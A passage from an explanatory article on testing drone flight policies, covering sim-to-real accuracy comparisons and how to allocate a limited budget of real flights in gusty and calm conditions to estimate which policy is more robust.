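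The accuracy measurements come from a figure-eight path flown without deliberate disturbances. On one small drone, the RAPTOR policy's error was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a policy trained specifically for that drone and 0.23 and 0.25 m for two others. The comparison figures come from an earlier paper. The result supports the claim that one network can fly many drones nearly as well as a specialised one, but it can't show that this network handles wind better. Demonstrations are more informative when something goes wrong. The bobbing, for example, was enough to show that the simulator had left out something important.

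### Spending a small number of real flights

Suppose the drone company can make only 120 real flights to check whether B is more robust than A. It should make them in the gust-heavy condition, where the simulator predicts a clear difference, with success rates of 41% and 68%. In moderate wind the simulated rates are 80% and 84%, and detecting a gap that small would take over 1,400 flights per policy. In much stronger wind, both policies might crash almost every time, leaving little difference to detect.

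The company needs both calm and gusty flights to estimate the interaction. It should make about two-thirds of the 120 flights in gusts, because those results vary more from flight to flight.

| Flights per policy | 95% margin for the lead in gusts | 95% margin for the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in gusts, none in calm air | ±17 points | cannot be estimated |
| 40 in gusts, 20 in calm air | ±21 points | ±25 points |

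If the real rates matched the simulated ones, the second plan would give an interaction of 32 points with an interval from about 7 to 57. These margins are approximate because A might not fail at all in 20 calm flights. If the real interaction were only 20 points, the interval would probably include zero, and the company would need more flights to settle the question.

The simulator may also be wrong about the wind speeds at which the policies perform differently. A few trial flights at two or three wind speeds, left out of the final count, would show whether both policies already fail in the chosen wind. Fans can repeat a wind speed, but the crew should measure the wind at the drone rather than rely on the fan's rating. They should also switch between the policies in random order and start every flight with a similarly charged battery.

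Automation can make a larger test practical. *AutoEval* (2025) ran trials on a real robot arm automatically, and its results matched those of human-run tests more closely than simulated results did. Automation would probably help less in drone tests, because a drone that crashes may need repairs before it can fly again.

The chosen wind is one where simulation predicts a large gap, so a real gap of 27 points there would not mean that customers gain 27 points on a typical day. To estimate their gain, the company would have to weight the gap in each condition by how often customers fly in it. It could use the simulator's predictions for untested wind speeds if the real flights had confirmed both the success rates and the gap at the tested speeds.
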